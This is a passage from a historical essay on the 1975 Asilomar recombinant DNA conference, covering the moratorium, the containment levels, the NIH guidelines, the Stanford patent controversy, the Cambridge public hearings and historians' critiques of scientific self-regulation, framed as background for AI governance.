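# Asilomar as a template for AI: from the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles to the 2025 anniversary meeting

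## 1972 to 1976: the recombinant DNA conference and what it decided

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended and agreed on safety conditions for a new kind of genetic experiment. Scientists had voluntarily halted some of these experiments the previous summer. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, issued rules that built on the conference's recommendations. People in other fields have since treated the meeting as a model for bringing experts together early to agree on limits for their own work. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009, and in January 2017 the non-profit Future of Life Institute held a conference there that produced the Asilomar AI Principles,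 a list of 23 principles for AI research and development.

How far the comparison with AI holds depends on details from the 1970s that short retellings tend to omit, such as which experiments the biologists stopped and who could enforce compliance. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) is the fullest account, a day-by-day history that draws on the conference tapes, several archives and interviews with participants. Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued the 1976 rules himself, so he was not a neutral observer.

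### A monkey virus and a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms, and that can multiply inside a living cell. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the procedure. A researcher extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The cuts leave matching ends, so fragments from the two sources can join when mixed. One fragment must be a vector, a piece of DNA that a cell will copy. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. The researcher then puts the joined molecule into a host cell, most often a bacterium. As the host divides, it passes on the foreign DNA along with its own, and one altered bacterium grows into a population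 of identical ones, called a clone.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium widely used in laboratories because biologists know it so well. The bacteria would then make copies of the virus's genes for cancer research. The trouble began with this plan, because SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine.

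Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes could infect a laboratory worker, multiply in the gut and spread from person to person. Nobody had shown that SV40 caused cancer in people, although it could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. People had already been exposed to the virus because some lots of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, contained it. Laboratory habits were also casual at the time, and Fredrickson recalls biologists handling viruses on open benches and sucking up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes.

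Berg at first saw no real danger, according to the historian Doogab Yi, but he consulted colleagues and by the end of 1971 had shelved the step that worried Pollack, putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes how close the laboratory had come to that step. David Jackson, another member of the group, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in October 1971. Mertz made the same kind of hybrid by a much easier method in June 1972, and destroyed it in a steriliser instead of putting it into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg never planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. Yi's version is more convincing, since it rests on what Mertz told the class in 1971, and Fredrickson also writes that Berg postponed that step.

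Berg also helped to organise a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. No press attended and, judging by the published proceedings, the scientists did not discuss recombinant DNA. They had not settled what risks were ethically acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the work.

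### The 1973 letter and the 1974 moratorium

By then the technique had become easy. Mertz and Ronald Davis had found in 1972 that one restriction enzyme, *Eco*RI, left sticky ends on any DNA it cut, so almost anyone with the enzyme could splice DNA from two sources. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used *Eco*RI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and the hybrid multiplied in *E. coli*.

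Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal week-long meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, urged the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. The chairs gave it about half an hour on the last morning, when some participants had left. Those still there voted to send and publish a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, the body of senior scientists that advises the US government, to set up a study committee.

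In what appears to be an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the version published in *Science* that September, they wrote that such molecules "may prove hazardous". The milder wording was closer to the evidence, because nobody had data showing harm. They did not propose that anyone stop work.

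The Academy then set up a committee, chaired by Berg, which proposed the halt. In autumn 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, showing that bacteria could copy animal genes. Other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked". Seven scientists met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974 and decided to call for a halt.

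Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, four of them added late. Cohen had learned that no plasmid expert was at the April meeting, feared that the committee would single out plasmid research, and threatened to publish a separate letter. Berg then brought in Cohen, followed by Boyer and two more Stanford scientists. So the signatories included people whose own experiments the moratorium would stop, and at least one had joined partly to protect his field.

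Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, did not call for a halt to all recombinant DNA research. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lacked them, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature.
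- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. Mertz's abandoned experiment was of this type.

The signatories asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" plans for a much larger class of work, splicing ordinary animal DNA into plasmids or bacterial viruses. They were cautious because many animal cells contain DNA sequences also present in certain tumour viruses. They asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They described the risk as potential rather than demonstrated, and accepted that worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost.

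Nobody was responsible for enforcing the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as universally observed. Some governments supported it. The French research agency, for example, imposed similar terms when it reviewed grants that summer. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own Type 1 experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions. Other scientists resented the moratorium. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory for intestinal bacteria, thought the Americans had put their case pompously. He had a particular reason to be annoyed, because *Nature* had left out a word when it printed the letter, which made it appear to ban research he had been doing for years.

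### The people at the conference

A committee under Berg planned the meeting in September 1974. Its working members were Berg, David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard, Singer, and Sydney Brenner of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes three groups of invited guests, namely people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help judge the hazards. Berg took suggestions, but Fredrickson is clear that Berg decided the final list.

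The organisers counted 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Other counts give about 150 participants, including 16 journalists, and Fredrickson's published list also has 16 journalists. The guests were overwhelmingly molecular biologists from universities and research institutes, with a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric, some government officials and four lawyers. Reporters could attend if they agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. The Academy sponsored the conference, and the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

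Few of the guests knew much about infectious disease. On the second day, Anderson asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the lack of ecologists. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed it. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the organisers had also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda.

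### Three and a half days at Asilomar

Baltimore opened the meeting on Monday by telling participants that, for their purposes, the hazards mattered more than the benefits or the biology. He warned that if they failed to reach a consensus, there was no one else to turn to. Much of the programme was still like an ordinary scientific conference, with experts presenting technical results to each other.

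The arguments started on Tuesday, when a working group on plasmids presented a long and cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics at Stanford, worried about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Watson called for ending the moratorium without the categorical restrictions the plasmid group wanted. He had signed the 1974 letter, and Singer immediately demanded to know what had changed in six months. Brenner asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

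Brenner also led the session in which he championed biological containment. Until then most of the discussion had been about physical containment, or laboratory barriers such as safety cabinets and airlocks. Under Brenner's approach, researchers would use bacteria and vectors so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. The idea was not wholly new, but it turned a dispute over whether to permit experiments into an engineering problem, which the participants were good at solving. That same night, a group that worked on a bacterial virus called lambda sketched a safer version of the virus.

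Some dissenters wanted looser rules, but Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted stricter ones. He refused to endorse his working group's report on animal viruses and wrote his own minority report, arguing that experiments with these viruses should wait until safer vectors existed. A day later the group issued an amended statement calling for both physical and biological containment, and all its signatories agreed to it.

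On Wednesday evening, lawyers addressed the conference. Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer married to Maxine Singer, chaired the session and told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would want a say in its risks. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on a part in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained that a laboratory whose organism made someone ill might be sued for negligence (failure to take reasonable care) or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He also raised workers' compensation and federal workplace safety regulation, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final word on recombinant DNA research.

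This alarmed the audience more than most of the biology had. According to Fredrickson, the scientists came away determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Most of the technical proposals had already been made, so fear of the courts does not fully explain the agreement. But the session suggests that the participants were thinking about their own freedom as well as public safety when they voted.

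The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement, and everyone received a copy on Thursday morning. Berg had only until noon and wanted an informal consensus, but Brenner suggested a vote on a simple proposition, that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. Agreeing on the details of containment was harder, and participants repeatedly tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

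Fredrickson reports "somewhere about four hands" against, but he attributes votes against to five people: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Kourilsky. Kourilsky remembered "four or five" votes against. Watson and Cohen had both signed the original moratorium letter. Fredrickson gives no tally of the votes in favour. Anderson, one of the conference's sharpest critics, said years later that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The text was also provisional when the participants voted on it. The organisers then redrafted it to include the morning's amendments and later written comments, and the Academy approved the result on 20 May 1975.

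### Matching containment to risk

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted stricter protection at the beginning, with adjustments as knowledge improved.

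They set out four levels. Each adds to the laboratory precautions of the level above it in the table.

| Level | Estimated risk | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | A new type of organism, but no sign that the added DNA will much change its ecology, make it much more harmful or prevent treatment | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, with safer ones to follow |
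| Moderate | A real chance of making something that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; transfers inside cabinets; filters on vacuum lines; low air pressure, so that air flows inwards | Appreciably less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Airlocks; changes of clothing; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

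Suppose a biologist in 1975 wants to study a monkey's genes. The quickest approach is a "shotgun" experiment, in which the biologist chops up all the monkey's DNA, splices the fragments at random into plasmids, and puts the plasmids into *E. coli*. Each bacterial colony then carries some piece of monkey DNA, and the biologist does not know at first which one. Most pieces will be harmless, but one might contain a dormant virus.

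Berg and colleagues considered such random fragments the hardest case to assess. They reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely than other animal DNA to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The biologist would therefore need a moderate-risk laboratory, and bacteria and vectors shown to be less able to grow outside it. The colonies would have to stay under those conditions until the biologist had fully characterised the fragments. The biologist could then grow them with ordinary vectors in the same laboratory, or move them to a low-risk one once safer vectors were available.

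The precautions required depended on the experiment. Random DNA fragments from a cold-blooded animal such as a frog would need only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria and vectors then available, unless the animal made something dangerous such as a toxin. A purified gene with a known, non-toxic function could go into ordinary vectors in the same kind of laboratory, whatever animal it came from. The organisers wanted scientists to defer some experiments regardless of containment: those with DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, those with toxin genes, and those with more than 10 litres of culture if the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

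The new scheme allowed scientists to link tumour-virus DNA to plasmids, which the 1974 letter's moratorium had stopped, if they used a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria and vectors. This made Mertz's old experiment permissible in principle. The scheme was stricter than the letter about ordinary animal DNA, setting fixed conditions for experiments that scientists had previously been asked only to weigh carefully. The weakened bacteria and vectors were still under development in February 1975, so even with the pause over, a biologist who followed the recommendations strictly would have had to keep waiting before doing the monkey experiment.

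### How the recommendations became rules

The conference had no power to enforce its statement, so Berg and colleagues could only urge individual scientists to use it as a guide until national authorities produced their own codes. In the United States that authority was NIH, which had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, as the moratorium letter had requested. The committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

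Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months and three drafts. The process was more open than the conference had been. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 and added consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment to the panel advising its director, Fredrickson. He released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar conditions they replaced.

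The structure still recognisably followed Asilomar's. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, ranging from standard good practice to an isolated maximum-security laboratory. Work with *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a weakened version, of which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm that survival limit. Every permitted experiment received both a P level and an EK level.

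The biologists relied heavily on weakened bacteria because they expected almost none to survive an escape. Singer assumed that a typical laboratory accident would involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. At the EK2 survival rate of one in 100 million, releasing 1,000 bacteria would leave an average of one survivor per 100,000 accidents. Cabinets and filters would reduce the risk further. The calculation depends on the survival rate, which NIH made developers prove before it would certify a system. By January 1977 it had certified three EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

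NIH also prohibited more experiments than the conference had, adding the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA and work likely to make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species. It kept the 10-litre limit for harmful products but allowed its committee to make exceptions for experiments of direct benefit to society.

The guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them through its funding. It required all the work it supported to comply, both in its own laboratories and in those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 of whom were to receive copies. Because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the country, most researchers in the field risked losing a grant if they broke the guidelines. Fredrickson preferred this arrangement to legislation because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over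 the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought that scientists would accept guidelines more readily and that NIH could revise them more easily as evidence came in.

This was only partly self-regulation, in which the people who work in a field make its rules. Scientists proposed the limits and did most of the drafting, but a government agency decided the final terms and made them a condition of its grants.

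The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, noted that the original guidelines bound only research with NIH support. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the scientists they funded. Foreign governments had to make their own arrangements, though several followed the American guidelines. Private companies were the largest gap. The National Library of Medicine credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with making the few private laboratories in the field comply, but in 1976 NIH said only that it hoped to influence organisations outside its control. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the conference, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the same year the guidelines were issued.

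## 1976 to 2026: historians' objections to the story of successful self-regulation

Paul Berg wrote several essays in the 2000s about why he thought the conference had succeeded. In one, published in *Nature* in 2008, he wrote that it "marked the beginning of an exceptional era for science" and for public discussion of science policy. Evilutionary Biologist's *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post that quotes the essay, draws the usual conclusion that decades of research have shown many of the scientists' fears to be unfounded. In a 2004 essay, Berg attributed the success to the participants' focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, summarise his view and write that he valued the conference for improving laboratory safety and avoiding strict government regulation.

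People who hold up 1975 as a precedent usually rely on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists saw the danger of recombinant DNA before anyone else and stopped the work themselves.
2. They then settled the safety question themselves.
3. The research proved safe, and the public trusted it.
4. Therefore researchers in other fields should handle their own dangerous techniques in the same way.

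Historians and sociologists have objected to every step of this story. Early critics include Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist who published a history of the controversy in 1982, and the historians Charles Weiner and Susan Wright. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has since made the most ambitious objection, which concerns democracy more than biology.

### Which danger, and who saw it first

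Scientists were clearly the first to worry that an organism made in a laboratory might infect people, which was the danger the conference dealt with, since hardly anyone else was in a position to. But other people were already arguing about what genetic engineering might do to society. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces a debate among West German philosophers, sociologists and biologists that began in the 1960s. They were reacting in part to a 1962 symposium, *Man and His Future*, where well-known scientists had talked about improving the human race.

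*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts a discussion in which Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Watson, made alarming proposals. He proposed a tax on children to encourage "more socially desirable" people to have more of them. He also suggested that a government could put a sterilising drug in everyone's food and give the antidote only to people with a licence to have children. Marc Klein, a French endocrinologist who had been a prisoner in Auschwitz, objected that such policies would reinforce existing inequalities, but nobody answered him. Joshua Lederberg, who later voted against the Asilomar statement, also took part.

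Berg faced the ethical argument in person in the summer of 1971, at a NATO summer school in Erice, Sicily. After he presented his planned experiments, about eighty people argued over beer until midnight about whether anyone should do such work. The journalist John Lear, whom Cobb quotes, wrote that Berg would rather have discussed health hazards but "couldn't get a word in edgewise". Cobb identifies two mistakes by Lear about Crick, so the details may be unreliable, but Berg's reported preference is consistent with the agenda his committee later drew up.

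Scientists in the United States made similar arguments. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about genetic manipulation of people. According to Yi, their warning interested Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, who taught a course on the possible medical, eugenic and military uses of the new techniques. Signer wanted a public discussion of "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". Janet Mertz, the student whose experiment set off the affair, took the course as an undergraduate, so she had heard the broader questions about two years before Robert Pollack telephoned Berg about tumour viruses.

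The claim that scientists saw the danger first is therefore true of laboratory accidents but false of most other things people feared. Several people who raised those other fears were also scientists, which makes it harder to excuse the conference for ignoring those concerns by saying they came from outsiders who did not understand the biology.

### Means without ends

Weiner objected that the participants had discussed "the means, not the ends", a phrase quoted in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025). Stevens and Newman campaign against some uses of biotechnology, but Weiner's description is accurate. He was comparing Asilomar with professional meetings between the Second World War and the early 1970s, where biologists had talked much more freely about where their work might lead.

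The organisers deliberately kept human genetic engineering and weapons off the agenda. Yi, drawing on Krimsky's history, reports that Baltimore left out human genetic engineering because its ethics and politics might obscure the technical discussion. The planners had briefly considered inviting speakers on social consequences. Donald Brown, who ran the working group on animal DNA, asked Signer about the risks of organisms that combined animal and bacterial genes. Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and control over the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him.

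Of Asilomar's omissions, biological weapons looks the worst in hindsight. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, even though the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with the problem. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, was not at the meeting. He probably could have achieved little there, since the Soviet delegates were unlikely to admit to the programme and the conference had no power to inspect anything. But he could have told the others that the treaty had not made the subject safe to ignore.

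Berg's reply, that the narrow agenda made agreement possible, is fairly convincing. The participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days, and a debate on eugenics would probably have prevented any agreement. A public forum held by the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977 supports his view. The programme included clergy, philosophers and a trade union official, and anyone could speak from the floor. Protesters held up a banner with a quotation from Hitler about creating the perfect race. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode built around recordings from the period, describes how the speakers still struggled to make progress on the larger questions. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, said that one turned "with relief" to safety because it was smaller and easier to handle. He regretted this, and wanted scientists to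 take the lead on the larger question.

Wald's wife, the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard, raised an objection at the forum that was partly about safety and partly about ethics. She feared that blurring the boundaries between species would have effects that nobody could foresee or reverse. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, had a similar worry about interfering with evolution. Containment levels were designed to stop particular organisms from escaping, so they did not address Hubbard's concern about a practice that might go on for centuries.

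Berg's reply explains why the conference could produce rules for laboratories, but it gives no reason to think that the omitted subjects were less important or that biologists had dealt with them.

### Interested parties

Most of the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments the rules covered. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, complained in 1976 that this was like letting the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the biologists had publicised a possible harm without having evidence of it, while tobacco companies hid the evidence they had. But King was right that the conference represented researchers far better than it represented laboratory cleaners, unions or public health departments. Even Roy Curtiss, who had done more than most to restrain his own research, told NIH in 1976 that people might think the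 scientists had a vested interest, and suggested bringing in civic groups.

Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan defends the 1975 guest list in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). He says so few people could do this work at the time that it was completely appropriate to put the experts in a room and let them deal with the dangers. He now thinks that researchers should not be the only people with a say. His defence explains why the experts had to be there, but not why others had to stay away when there was room for lawyers and reporters.

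Critics have also questioned the scientists' motives. In 1974 Baltimore told an audience at MIT that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would be too restrictive. Stevens and Newman quote this as a damaging admission. But in the same talk he said that researchers were stuck between their own self-interest and the public interest, which sounds more like unease than a calculated attempt to avoid regulation. The lawyers at Asilomar added to the fear of regulation by warning, as Capron recalls in Connecticut Public's report, that less well informed and less sympathetic people could step in if the scientists were not careful. Cobb concludes that most participants accepted reform because they expected federal regulation to be harsher.

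The evidence for this motive is good, since some of it comes from an organiser speaking before the event. The motive does not make the rules bad, because people often behave responsibly to avoid being forced to. But if fear of legislation helped to produce the agreement, a field without that fear may not be able to copy it.

Once NIH had issued its guidelines, scientists fought legislation openly. Wright divided critics of the draft guidelines into those who thought research was spreading faster than knowledge of its risks, those who pointed out that privately funded work would escape the rules, and those who wanted more public representation. Members of Congress took up some of these complaints and introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy asked Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, whether companies were taking adequate precautions, and Fredrickson replied that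 they probably were but he did not know. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September, and Congress passed none of the bills. Wright called the outcome for private companies a "non-decision". According to Distillations, lobbying by scientists was a large part of the reason the bills failed, and some of the witnesses had helped to organise Asilomar.

### The patent

The critics' most embarrassing evidence concerns Stanford's attempt to patent the technique. Yi reconstructed the affair from letters in the university's archives. In 1974, shortly before the moratorium letter, the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached several scientists, including Berg and Stanley Cohen. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen also hesitated,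 but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profits from basic research to private companies.

On 24 June 1974 Cohen gave Stanford a formal description of the invention, naming himself and Boyer as the inventors. A month later the moratorium letter appeared with both their names on it. Stanford filed the patent application in November.

Stanford's lawyer then asked the people who had worked with Cohen and Boyer to sign away any claim to be co-inventors. John Morrow, who had supplied the frog DNA for their best-known experiment, refused, and so did another co-author, Robert Helling. On 23 January 1975, a month before the conference, Morrow wrote to Berg. He also wrote to Cohen and Boyer, asking how they could patent methods when NIH had paid for most of the work. Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" to discover the application a few weeks before the meeting. Reimers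 had already sounded Berg out about patents, so Berg was presumably shocked that Stanford had gone ahead.

Reimers told a Stanford administrator on 10 February that the biochemists were troubled that the university was seeking a patent on gene transplantation while its own scientists were advising everyone else to "go slow". In Berg's office they discussed abandoning the application or giving the invention to an outside body, but Stanford kept both. The university's lawyers said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would benefit personally.

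Berg was afraid that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most people at the conference do not seem to have known about it. Helling did, and asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb thinks that if the news had got out, people would have seen the whole attempt at self-regulation as "a way of getting rich quick".

The objection is that most of the roughly 150 people who met to decide how to restrict a technique did not know that two of their colleagues were the named inventors on a patent application for it. They might have voted the same way, but they should have had the chance to take the application into account. There is no good evidence that the patent influenced the rules, and Cohen, one of the inventors, voted against the final statement and lost.

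Stanford later presented the patent as a safety measure. When scientists challenged Cohen about it at a symposium in June 1976, he said the university would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have closed part of the gap that NIH had left. But Reimers had admitted in an August 1974 letter that the main safeguard against misuse was the responsible conduct of scientists. After the symposium, Cohen privately told Reimers that he would not mind if Stanford gave up the patent.

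### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Critics of Asilomar often cite events in Cambridge the following year as an example of another way to make the decision. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there at P3, the second-strictest of the four NIH containment levels. The city required a public meeting before construction. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Harvard announced the meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper on 19 February 1976. The notice mentioned animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

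Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's internal review. In June a Boston weekly ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci had been fighting the university for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. His more serious reason for taking an interest was that his supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put factories. He also suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

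The council began its hearings in June, on the day NIH released its guidelines, and Maxine Singer brought a copy. The hearings ran past midnight on both days, with television cameras present and a banner that read "No recombination without representation". Vellucci wanted a guarantee that there was no risk, but Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist who hoped to use the new laboratory, could tell him only that the risk was extraordinarily low.

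David Clem, a councillor, had concluded that he was not competent to judge the scientific risk, so he took the more useful approach of looking at how the scientists had made their rules. In the recording that Distillations uses, he asks Singer whether she believes in civilian control of the military. She replies that this is not really on the topic. Clem says that it is the fundamental issue, because people with a vested interest in an activity should not be in charge of regulating it. King said at the hearings that choosing one pipette over another was a scientific question, but that whether to go ahead with the research was a question of social policy, which the people who paid the taxes and bore the risk should decide.

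Vellucci proposed a two-year ban, but the council settled for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents. The board included a nun, an engineer and Krimsky, who was then beginning his work on the controversy. Its members met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours hearing evidence and deliberating. They ran the inquiry as a kind of citizens' court, asking whether the scientists could show that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

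In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines if laboratories also monitored their workers' health and checked whether recombinant organisms survived or escaped. The council put the recommendations into a city ordinance and banned work that needed a P4 laboratory. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also applied to privately funded research.

This result was close enough to the scientists' own rules that both defenders and critics of Asilomar can cite it. Defenders can point out that the residents spent months on the problem and largely agreed with the experts, so the public lost little by being absent in 1975. The board even accepted the narrow agenda, writing that the philosophical issues were outside its remit. But if the residents could reach a sensible decision, the scientists had less reason to fear letting them take part. The residents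 also dealt with private laboratories, which neither the conference nor NIH had managed to do. The board argued that its mixed membership had helped, because nobody on it was worrying about Harvard losing grants or researchers. That seems right insofar as the scientists at Asilomar could hardly have avoided such worries.

The ordinance hindered research. Baltimore complained to the provost of MIT that the city forbade research that NIH allowed, adding, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT and Cold Spring Harbor. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but thought that any lack of suitably safe organisms was a reason to create them.

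Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, revisited the hearings in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science*. Rice's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, which introduces the essay, calls the review board one of the earliest examples of direct public involvement in governing biotechnology and says its policies helped make Cambridge a global centre of the industry.

Scheffler supports the economic claim with evidence from company papers. When Biogen was choosing a site for its American laboratory in 1980, an executive noted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but that the battle there "has been fought", while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Biogen discovered that the council had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and helped the city write a new one. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring, and in return it did not have to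 renew its permit every year. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city refused to grant a permit. The company tried Boston next and ended up in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

Biogen had reasons besides the rules to choose Cambridge, since its American advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT. Genentech prospered in South San Francisco, which it chose partly to avoid local demands for regulation. Scheffler's evidence still refutes the fear that public involvement would drive the research away. Vellucci himself changed his mind and cut the ribbon at a new Biogen plant.

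### Deference and distrust

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its rules than in the approach to self-regulation that it "crystallized". Under this approach, scientists take responsibility for governing themselves, and in doing so are supposed to win public trust and secure the benefits of the technology. A conference with better rules or a few more guests would therefore not satisfy him. He says the meeting's admirers see scientists as steering between two dangers, the risks of the technology and "public reaction and overregulation", a view that treats the public as one of the hazards.

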